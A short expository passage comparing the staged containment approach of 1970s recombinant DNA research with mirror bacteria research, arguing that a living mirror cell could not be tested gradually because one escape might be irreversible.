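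The biologists of 1975 could start with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms, look for problems, and loosen the rules gradually. The most important difference with mirror bacteria is that researchers could follow only the first part of this approach, using isolated mirror molecules. The later part would require a living mirror cell, and if the warning is right, a single escape of that cell could be irreversible.
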